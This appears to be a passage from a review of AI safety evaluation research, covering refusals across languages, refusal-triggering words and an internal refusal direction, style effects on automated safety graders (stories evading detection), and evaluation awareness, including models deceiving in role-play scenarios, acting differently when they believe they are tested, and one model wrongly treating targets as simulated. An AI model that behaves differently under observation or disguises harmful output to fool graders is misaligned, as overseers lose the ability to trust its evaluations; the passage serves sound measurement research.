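Neither *d′* nor *c* measures whether a model understood the request. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that process sound and images, therefore sorts responses to harmful requests by whether the model understood the request and whether it refused. Only refusals of requests the model understood are good evidence of a working safeguard.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether models understood the requests. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers judged 120 responses from each of six models in each language. The table gives the results for three of the models.

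| Model | Language | Refused | Gave harmful content | Showed understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69% | 13% | 98% |
| | Pidgin | 67% | 12% | 98% |
| | Yoruba | 55% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34% | 13% | 99% |
| | Pidgin | 27% | 28% | 87% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 47% | 18% | 50% |
| | Pidgin | 37% | 23% | 55% |
| | Yoruba | 1% | 41% | 72% |

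Qwen3 32B in Yoruba is the safest entry in the table by harmful content alone, but it almost never refused and showed understanding of only 8% of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B also showed understanding of 8% in Yoruba, and some of its responses just repeated the prompt. Neither result is much evidence of how a model with better Yoruba would respond.

For these two models, harmful responses were most common in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful content in 34% of responses in English, 46% in Pidgin and 11% in Yoruba. Both models seem to have understood Pidgin well enough to help with many of the requests, but to have refused less reliably than in English. If this pattern is general, improving a model's knowledge of a language could make it less safe in that language for a while. An evaluator who looked only at harmful content would then see a decline in safety and miss the improvement in comprehension.

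Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood half of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. They looked for responses that demonstrated understanding, and a brief refusal demonstrates very little. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests, so many of those refusals probably counted as failures to understand. Refusals cannot explain the 8% understanding rate of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, because those models hardly refused anything. A better check would be to have the model explain or translate the request separately, or to include harmless questions of similar difficulty.

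Other studies have found the same confusion in other languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated audit to classify 200 harmless responses from four small models to harmful requests in Chinese and Hindi. The audit classed 40.0% as real refusals, while another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For proprietary models, 65.6% to 92.2% of such responses were real refusals, depending on the language. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "incidental non-assistance". On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge model rated the language quality of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at 74.1 in English and 8.4 on average in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99.0 and 86.2, so the problem is much smaller in at least one recent proprietary model.

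### Partly translated requests

Confusion does not explain every change in refusals. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each of 190 harmful requests into the requested action and the harmful subject. They translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish, left the rest in English, and compared refusals of the two versions.

Most of the differences were small. Refusal rates for the two versions differed by about 5.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash in both languages and DeepSeek in Spanish, and by half a point for DeepSeek in Chinese. None of these differences was significant after a correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of requests however the researchers mixed the languages. The exception was Mistral Small 4 in Spanish, with a difference of 13.7 points. Its decision changed between versions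 on 30 requests, and 28 of those changes were in the same direction.

Mistral Small 4 refused one version of the Spanish requests less often and gave unsafe help 11.1 percentage points more often on that version, so most of the lost refusals became unsafe answers. This is evidence against confusion as the cause, since we would expect a confused model to give more useless answers rather than more harmful ones.

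In a separate test, the researchers also asked Gemini to restate both parts of each prompt, which it did correctly for 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests where it correctly restated both versions being compared, refusal rates differed by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, about the same as before. This is reasonable evidence that confusion isn't the main cause, although dropping the prompts it failed to restate leaves a different and probably easier set of requests.

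The study cannot show whether the changes in refusals reflect how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or how cautious it is overall. It included only 50 harmless requests, and the differences for those ranged from −8.0 to 6.0 points, none distinguishable from zero. The two parts of a request also differ in length, so one version contained more foreign text than the other.

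### One word in eight models

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word can affect refusals. They tested eight open models with at most 27 billion parameters, sending each prompt ten times. In one experiment, they added an unrelated alarming word to 130 harmful requests that all the models answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

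In a separate chat, the researchers asked Qwen3.5 4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. Adding the word at the end raised refusals by 33 points even on requests where the model could reliably identify it as the misplaced word.

Alarming words can have the same effect on harmless requests. Adding words that Qwen3.5 4B was especially sensitive to raised its refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted. This experiment is therefore a poor test of surface style, because a reader who took the word seriously might also think the request had changed.

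Replacing a word with a synonym comes closer to a pure change of style. Zhang and colleagues did this in harmless requests that the models had refused, and refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Refusals could have fallen by chance because only refused requests were retested, but replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed refusals by at most 2 points.

Not all the synonyms preserved the prompts' meaning. Two other language models checked whether each edited prompt still asked for the same thing. One accepted 61% of the edits and the other 79%. On the edits that both accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of style. One-word edits also lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 1 to 10 points when both models accepted the edit.

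### The internal direction

While it processes a prompt, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. To look for one that alarming words have in common, Zhang and colleagues used the following procedure in each model:

1. They added 24 alarming words, one at a time, to the end of 96 prompts, and did the same with 24 neutral words of similar length.
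2. They recorded the model's internal state just before it began its response.
3. For each prompt and pair of words, they subtracted the state with the neutral word from the state with the alarming one.
4. They averaged the differences over all prompts and pairs.

In symbols, the difference for prompt *p* and word pair *w* is

*D* = *μ* + *A*ₚ + *B*𝓌 + *I*,

where *μ* is the average, *A* is specific to the prompt, *B* is specific to the word, and *I* depends on the combination. In Qwen3.5 4B, the average accounted for 30% of the size of the differences and the choice of word for only 15%. Most of the alarming words therefore pushed the model's state in much the same direction, whatever they meant.

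The direction also predicted refusals on new prompts. The further an added word moved a model's state along it, the more refusals tended to rise, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.77. To test whether the direction causes refusals, the researchers pushed a model's state along it without changing the prompt, which raised refusals by 4 to 39 points. Pushing the state the other way after an alarming word removed 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

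To test whether the direction affects discrimination or caution, they shifted Qwen3.5 4B's state away from refusal by increasing amounts and measured refusals on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that look harmful. With the largest shift, refusals fell from 98.6% to 94.5% on the harmful requests and from 88.6% to 67.1% on the harmless ones. The model became less cautious (*c* rose from −1.70 to −1.02), but how well it told the two kinds of request apart did not change noticeably (*d′* went from 0.99 to 1.16, a difference small enough to be chance).

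Zhang and colleagues then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5 4B along its direction, and made similar tables for the other models. Sixty words were in the most alarming 1% for all eight models, but the full tables agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.81. A benchmark's vocabulary could therefore make one model look more cautious than another, and no single list of words to avoid would fix this for every model.

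### Recognizing harm without refusing

An earlier paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), reported that adding one "refusal direction" to a model's internal state made it refuse harmless instructions, and that removing it effectively disabled refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later complicated that account by examining 11 directions that produce different kinds of refusal, such as objecting on ethical grounds or saying that the request is unclear.

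A model may also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal were almost unrelated in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with a *d′* of 5.01. If such a model fails to refuse a harmful request in an unusual style, it might have recognized the harm without this leading to a refusal. However, only two of the four models in the study clearly based their refusals on harmfulness.

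Aziz and colleagues found signs of a faulty link in languages with little online text. They derived a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of text and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in the original ten languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. In signal detection theory, this would appear as a higher *c*, even though the scores fell and the threshold did not change.

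They then built a classifier from these scores, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, and used it to strengthen or weaken the direction as the model responded. Averaged over three models and six languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 34 to 54.5 points. So the models held usable information about harm that had not been reflected in their refusals. That information was probably less reliable than in English, since an 85% chance of ranking a pair correctly corresponds to a *d′* of only about 1.5. And in Qwen2.5 7B, about two thirds of the remaining failures occurred even though the classifier had correctly classified the request as harmful and strengthened the direction.

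Klerings and colleagues make a similar argument about grammar. They trained a simple classifier on models' internal states for requests in one grammatical form, and it identified harmful requests about equally well in all eight forms. But its accuracy was only around 70%, while Gemma 2 2B's own decisions were right 84% of the time on both forms in the earlier table. A classifier that misses so much of the information in a model's internal states could also miss a drop in the model's ability to recognize harmful requests when the grammar changes.

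Their experiments on the cause are more convincing. Strengthening an internal feature of Gemma 2 2B that represents a grammatical form made the model refuse every harmful request it had fulfilled in the other forms. Strengthening random features reversed only 18% of the decisions on harmful requests. Strengthening the grammatical feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless requests it had answered, which again looks like a change in caution.

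The researchers traced this sensitivity to training data. In the three public datasets they examined, one grammatical form made up 59% to 87% of the prompts, depending on the dataset and training stage. They then trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with safety examples only in that form and one with examples in many forms. On the form where the first version did worst, it gave harmful help in at least one of ten tries for 85% of requests, compared with 8% for the second version. On the form most common in the training data, the share rose from 0% in the first version to 23% in the second. The second version had fewer safety examples in that form, while most of its other training prompts still used it. Varied safety data made the model much less sensitive to grammar overall, but a developer who tested only the usual form would have concluded that it made the model less safe.

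## Do automated graders react to style too?

Most of the refusal studies used a model to label the responses. If a prompt's style carries over into the response, the grading model may label the same content differently. DROP's exact-match rule did this when only the spelling or format of an answer changed.

### How a prompt's style reaches the grader

Models copy some features of a user's style and ignore others. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models continue conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. The models generally adapted to the previous speaker's vocabulary and turn length, often more than the people in the original conversations did. Models trained to follow instructions usually adapted less.

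Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured this in chatbots that people actually use. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in other varieties and registers, then compared the responses. Their convergence ratio is 0 if the responses do not differ in style and 1 if they differ as much as the requests do. These are the results for five deployed chatbots:

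| Style of the request | Convergence ratio |
|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Informal register | At most 0.053 |
| African American English | At most 0.009 |

These chatbots respond mostly in standard English whether the user writes in standard or African American English, so a grader would have little dialect to react to. British spelling and Pidgin carry over more from prompt to response. Formal register also carried over in the open models that Kou and colleagues tested. But the ratio counts only the typical features of each variety, so it would not show whether a response became longer or more hesitant.

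### A false gap between equally safe responses

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses in formal English and 1,000 in casual English, and 100 in each set are harmful. The grader misses more of the harmful responses when they are casual:

| | Formal responses | Casual responses |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Harmful responses that the grader misses | 10% | 30% |
| Harmless responses that it wrongly flags | 2% | 2% |
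| Responses flagged | 90 + 18 = 108 | 70 + 18 = 88 |
| Measured harmful rate | 10.8% | 8.8% |

The model appears safer in casual English, although the two sets are equally safe. In general, if *h* is the true share of harmful responses, *m* the grader's miss rate and *f* its rate of false alarms, then

measured rate = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*.

Now suppose the grader misses 10% of harmful responses in both styles but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless casual ones. The measured rate for casual English becomes 13.5%, and the model appears less safe. The 3-point rise in false alarms changes the measured rate more than the 20-point rise in misses did, because there are nine times as many harmless responses as harmful ones.

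### Lists, news and stories

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety graders on 100 human-labeled responses, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a list, a news report and a story, and people labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Agreement between the new and original labels was between 0.99 and 1.0. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each grader missed.

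| Grader | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's grader | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Stories made three of the four graders miss more harmful responses, while lists made almost no difference. There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's five additional misses could be due to chance. The other two graders missed 12 and 10 more.

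HarmBench's grader also raised fewer false alarms on stories (14%, down from 22%), so much of the change was a general shift away from labeling responses harmful. In signal detection terms, its criterion rose from −0.20 to 0.36. If 10% of a benchmark's responses were harmful, these error rates would produce measured harm rates of 28.6% for the originals and 19.0% for the stories. Three quarters of that drop would come from fewer false alarms, although the study emphasizes missed harm.

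Layout can affect general-purpose graders too. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) asked five models to choose between two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (marks for headings, lists and bold type). On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%. The models were judging overall quality, so the test doesn't show that markdown makes a response look safer.

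### Additions that leave the response intact

A rewrite can change the content of a response as well as its style. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by adding fixed text before or after 600 responses from older models and leaving the responses unchanged. Half were harmful and half were refusals. Some of the nine additions changed only the tone, while others also made a new claim.

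The next table covers five of the eight graders, two of which are GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are guard models, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies also use them to filter live conversations. The first two columns of figures show the share of a grader's correct labels that became wrong with whichever single addition changed the most of them. The last column shows how often the grader gave different labels when it labeled the same text three times.

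| Grader | Tone only | With a new claim | Repeated grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 4.8% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 3.6% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The largest effects, between 8% and 20%, all came from additions that made a new claim. Whether these count as style is debatable. They added to what the response said, but they left the harmful content intact, so a grader that judged content should not have changed its label. Additions that changed only the tone give a better estimate of the effect of pure style. They made an average of 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct labels wrong and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's.

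Random variation does not explain the 19.9%. The addition changed 58 labels from unsafe to safe and only two from safe to unsafe. Taking the majority of three labels still left the figure at 18.2%. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more labels than it did when it regraded identical text, so not all automated safety graders have this weakness.

The percentages in the table exclude cases where an addition corrected a wrong label. One tone-only addition led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 more of the 300 harmful responses and caused no new misses. Its flip rate is therefore 0%, even though it raised the measured harmful rate by 5.3 points.

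Shortening GPT-4o-mini's grading instructions reduced the largest effect of style from 19.9% to 1.7%. In the general version, the researchers had already instructed it to judge content and not tone. In the shorter version, they instructed it to check only whether specific, usable harmful content was present. They did not test the largest models as graders, and the shorter instructions might help those less.

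To check that the flips were errors, two people labeled a sample that included 100 of them, and the human labels confirmed 90. In the other ten, the source benchmark had wrongly labeled a response as a refusal. One labeler was an author of the study, and the other labeled only 40 items.

An earlier study, *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), found that graders can react to the same feature in opposite ways. It had 11 models judge which of two responses was safer. When the responses were identical except for an apologetic opening, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the one with the apology. In more realistic comparisons between two models' responses, adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the grader and lowered it by 8 when Command R was. Making responses wordier without changing their meaning changed the win rate by less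 than 2.5 points with every grader.

Models often apologize when they refuse, so a grader can agree with people on ordinary responses partly by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust to stylistic features like these. Using a panel of graders helped, but even the best panel still reacted to them.

### Typing errors and bias labels

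In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how typing errors affect labels for social bias. They used 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. Four graders decided whether each response favored one of the people or neither, and decided again after the researchers added errors to about 30% of the words.

| Grader | Labels changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
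|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

Typing errors raised the share of responses judged to favor someone by 6.2 percentage points when Llama 3.1 8B was the grader, but by only 0.2 points when GPT-5.4 was. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader must understand the whole response to see that it is neutral, but may need only a fragment to conclude that it takes a side.

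The errors also affected the names, so a weak grader may have been unable to tell the people apart. No one checked whether human readers would interpret the responses the same way with and without the errors. A response can also favor one person without expressing a stereotype.

These results matter more for grading posts that people write than for grading model outputs, which rarely contain misspellings. In the study of requests for writing help, open models did not copy their users' misspellings.

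### Refusals that were not refusals

A grader can also mistake a hesitant answer for a refusal. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. A small Gemma model labeled 218,901 of the responses as refusals. Three people checked 500 of these and found that 27.2% contained a real answer, often a number after a disclaimer.

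The researchers then applied a set of rules to all the labeled refusals and marked 79,818 of them (36.5%) as probably not refusals. The same rules had marked only 27.6% of the sample of 500. That difference is too large to be chance in a random sample, so the sample probably did not represent the whole collection well. People also confirmed only 89% of the cases the rules had marked in the sample. The true share of mislabeled refusals is probably between a quarter and a little over a third.

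The grader's errors were concentrated in models that write long, hedged responses. The study measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting these errors reduced that gap from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B, but the average across all the models fell only from 7.3 to 6.2, so the general conclusion barely changed.

These were survey questions, not harmful requests, so the error rate may be quite different in a safety evaluation. But if a prompt's style made a model hedge more, a grader like this one would count more refusals even if the model answered just as often.

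### Do model graders remove prompt sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues found that using a model as grader removed most of the variation in average scores between prompt templates. Their grader received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it, so this finding does not contradict the evidence on safety graders. Replacing that grader with another model changed each tested model's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than one percentage point. In contrast, GPT-5.5's measured fulfillment rate on the same harmful requests was 17.0% with one grader and 3.4% with another.

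A safety grader usually has no answer key. It has to judge how much detail counts as real help and whether the information is dangerous, and people can disagree about both. The wording of its instructions can therefore greatly affect its grades. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among versions that differed only in surface wording, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

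Most of that variation came from requests about copyright, which made up a quarter of the benchmark. The harmful rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points between versions, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that it is often unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which instructions gave the most accurate results. An evaluator who grades formal and casual responses with the same instructions won't mistake an effect of changing the instructions for an effect of style. But the choice of instructions can still change how strongly the grader reacts to style, as it did for GPT-4o-mini.

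Graders of correctness can also react to style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on mathematics, programming and essays, and reports that informal language received the heaviest penalties in every subject, even when the grader was instructed to ignore style. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), eight graders scored identical content in different languages, and the prompted graders gave the highest average scores to Hindi and Hebrew and some of the lowest to Italian, French and Spanish. An answer key probably protects against much of this, but *JudgeSense* argues that evaluators should measure a grader's sensitivity instead of assuming it has none.

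### How to audit a grader

Educational testing offers a model for such an audit. In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,875 student essays for content and told it to ignore language errors. They then added spelling errors or Spanish words to the essays and had it score them again. They also had it score each original essay twice, to see how much the scores varied when the text stayed the same.

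Researchers compared both the average score change and the spread of the changes, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. Among the weakest essays, adding Spanish words similar to the English ones raised one score from 15 to 60 out of 100 and lowered another from 45 to 0. Spelling errors had the largest effect overall, though they also altered the most words.

An evaluator could audit a safety grader in a similar way:

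1. Take a sample of the tested model's responses that includes plenty of harmful and harmless ones.
2. Rewrite each response in the styles of interest, and make a plain paraphrase as a control.
3. Have people label every version without seeing the grader's labels, and set aside any rewrite that changed the content.
4. Have the grader label every version, and label the originals several times to measure random variation.
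5. For each style, report how many labels changed in each direction, along with the miss rate and false-alarm rate against the human labels.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) automates part of this for guard models by having one language model paraphrase the responses and another check that the meaning is the same. That makes large audits less work, but the checking model may miss some changes in meaning, so people should still label a sample. The audit also needs enough responses, because even if none of 300 labels changes, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%.

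With error rates for each style, the evaluator can also correct the scores by solving the earlier formula for the true rate:

*h* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

In the invented example, this gives 0.088/0.88 = 10% for the formal responses and 0.068/0.68 = 10% for the casual ones, so the false gap disappears. The result depends on how well the evaluator knows the error rates. If the 30% miss rate for casual English came from only 50 harmful responses, its margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, and the corrected rate for casual responses could be from about 8% to 12%.

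## Do models behave differently when a prompt reads like a test?

A benchmark rewritten in casual English or in dialect may still look like a test. The prompt may offer four lettered options, give exactly the facts needed for the answer, or describe an office intrigue that few people would type into a chatbot. These features are part of a prompt's style, just as spelling is, and every version of the benchmark may share them. If they change how a model behaves, all the versions could be misleading in the same way about its behavior in ordinary use.

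Layout can change a model's answers directly, as studies of option labels and separators found. A model may also recognize from the prompt that it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness", and act on that. Its suspicion may appear in its written reasoning or only in its internal state. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model could lack evaluation invariance even if spelling and dialect had no effect on it.

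### Making test prompts look like real use

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect by disguising a test. They used 371 role-play prompts, each describing a character with a reason to lie and a question for that character to answer. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They scored each prompt for how much it resembled real use. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, in this case that of Llama 3.3 70B.
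2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each prompt, removing labels and lists and turning the scenario into one conversational paragraph.
3. They kept the version with the highest score, or the original if no version scored higher.
4. Six models answered both the original and the selected prompts, and a panel of three other models labeled each answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

The table shows the results for five of the models, calculated from the paper's counts.

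| Model | Deceptive, original prompts | Deceptive, rewritten prompts | Change in points | Relative change | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.3% | 26.1% | −29.1 | −53% | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 55.0% | −35.6 | −39% | +22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 39.7% | −23.5 | −37% | +18.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.4% | 69.7% | −22.7 | −25% | +14.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.4% | 75.7% | −2.7 | −3% | +1.3 |

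The paper reports that deceptive answers fell by 29% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these figures are percentage points. Gemini's drop was larger in points, while Claude's was larger relative to its starting rate, at more than half compared with about two fifths. The rate for the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell by 39 points. The test may have favored Llama because the researchers had selected the prompts by reading its internal state.

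It's doubtful that the rewriting kept the request the same. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks what happened. In the rewrite, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell their manager. Claude made up an excuse in the first case and recommended honesty in the second. An assistant could respond this way without suspecting a test, because the first prompt asks it to play a part and the second asks for advice. The stakes also differ, because a real person might follow the advice. Xiong and colleagues checked all 371 rewrites by hand and judged that the intent was unchanged, but going from acting to advising seems a larger change than most paraphrases in earlier studies.

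The probe's scores also don't match the size of the effect well. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, or 43 prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 132 fewer deceptive answers. At least 89 of those must have come from prompts that were on the same side of the threshold before and after. Prompts whose scores rose more tended to lose more deceptive answers, but a rewrite that moved further from role play toward a personal question could have raised the score and changed the answer for separate reasons. The researchers also tried random rewriting, which hardly moved the probe's scores, but they don't report how it affected the models' answers.

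The comparison doesn't separate the look of the prompt from the task, which would have required asking for advice in both layouts or for role play in both. The result is therefore good evidence that a deception score depends heavily on how the scenario is posed, but weak evidence that the models noticed a test. Although the paper opens with a warning that benchmarks overestimate how trustworthy models are, the models in its own data looked less honest on the benchmark prompts.

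### Recognizing a test or recognizing its layout

Much of the other evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that a probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. But evaluation prompts usually look like exams and deployment prompts like chat, so a probe can succeed by detecting the layout.

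Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its purpose by using evaluation and deployment prompts in both test-like and conversational formats. The evaluation prompts were exam questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues. The deployment prompts were users' messages to ChatGPT from the ShareGPT collection, both as written and after a model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or word problems. Devbunova trained two probes on the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, one in the usual way, on exam questions against ordinary user messages, and the other on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe labeled a prompt as an evaluation.

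| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User messages in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User messages as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe had learned to detect exam format. It classified nearly all the reformatted user messages as evaluations and none of the dialogue lines. Tone made no difference, since the probe classified almost none of the user messages as evaluations when they were rewritten in formal academic English without the exam layout. This is a problem for Xiong and colleagues' method because they instructed their rewriter to remove labels, lists and other formatting, so a higher score from their probe may mean only that a prompt looked less like a benchmark.

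The second probe's success is less impressive than it looks, because Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, and every deployment prompt came originally from ShareGPT. The probe could have learned what ShareGPT users write about, or what MuTual dialogues sound like, without learning anything about evaluation. The appendix provides some evidence of this. Neither probe labeled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as an evaluation, though all of them were test prompts.

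Calling the 94.5% an error rate may also be too harsh. Few users send questions with four lettered options, so a reader who saw one might reasonably guess that it was a test. The finding still matters to evaluators because, if exam layout alone can produce the signal, it will also appear in ordinary use whenever a student pastes in a multiple-choice homework question, and it may be absent from a test that looks like a chat.

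Neither probe shows whether the model *behaves* differently, because Devbunova measured only internal states.

### Open models and stated context

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters can recognize evaluations and how they behave during them. The models first judged whether chat transcripts came from evaluations. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Qwen3 14B, would tell which was which 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people in earlier work and 50% for guessing. Further training to follow instructions improved recognition more reliably than larger size did, and turning on reasoning made almost no difference.

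On Devbunova's prompts, the best result fell to 62%. Gemma 2 9B went from 68% to 51% and Llama 3.1 8B from 64% to 49%, so both had probably relied on format. The drop may overstate the models' weakness, because the opening line of an everyday dialogue contains very little evidence that it came from a benchmark.

The researchers then tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, adding different statements about the context. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real, and to 13.2% with a statement that a grader would assess the response. Both statements may have made the models more careful by suggesting that the answer has consequences. If the models were only behaving better under observation, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Another framing barely changed average compliance but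 raised it by 30 points in Qwen2 7B.

These statements add information to a prompt, so they are not changes of surface style. The study also didn't test a neutral statement of similar length. Its only control used identical harmless prompts, which shows that the measurements were repeatable but not that the *content* of the added sentences mattered. The results also depended heavily on the grading method. Of the 140 comparisons between framed and original requests, 21 were significant when a language model graded the responses, but only one was when the researchers searched them for keywords.

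Refusals can fall without compliance rising much. On 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, a change of framing lowered one 8-billion-parameter model's outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in responses that fitted neither label.

Models that were better at recognizing tests tended to change their behavior less between framings (a rank correlation of −0.79), and controlling for size hardly affected this. If recognizing tests made models change their behavior, the correlation should have been positive. It was also the only significant one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness. A model's score on one measure therefore does little to predict its score on another, and none of the measures can replace a direct comparison of behavior.

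### Which way does the effect go?

Experiments that change a model's belief about being tested have found opposite effects on harmful behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior and injecting it decreased that behavior. Nayan and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3.1 8B. Shifting the model's internal state toward "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and shifting it toward "deployment" made it comply with fewer, by about 7.5 points each way. Random shifts had no such effect.

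Other results are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models, and another in which adding or removing written thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on open reasoning models.

Models may be responding to what they think a test is for. A scenario that tempts a model to deceive its supervisor looks like a test of honesty, so a model that recognizes it has a reason to be honest. A role-play prompt looks like a request to stay in character, so the model may treat lying as the right answer. Believing that a situation is artificial can also make harm seem unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.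 If this explanation is right, no general correction would turn a test score into a score for ordinary use.

### How often models consider that they are being tested

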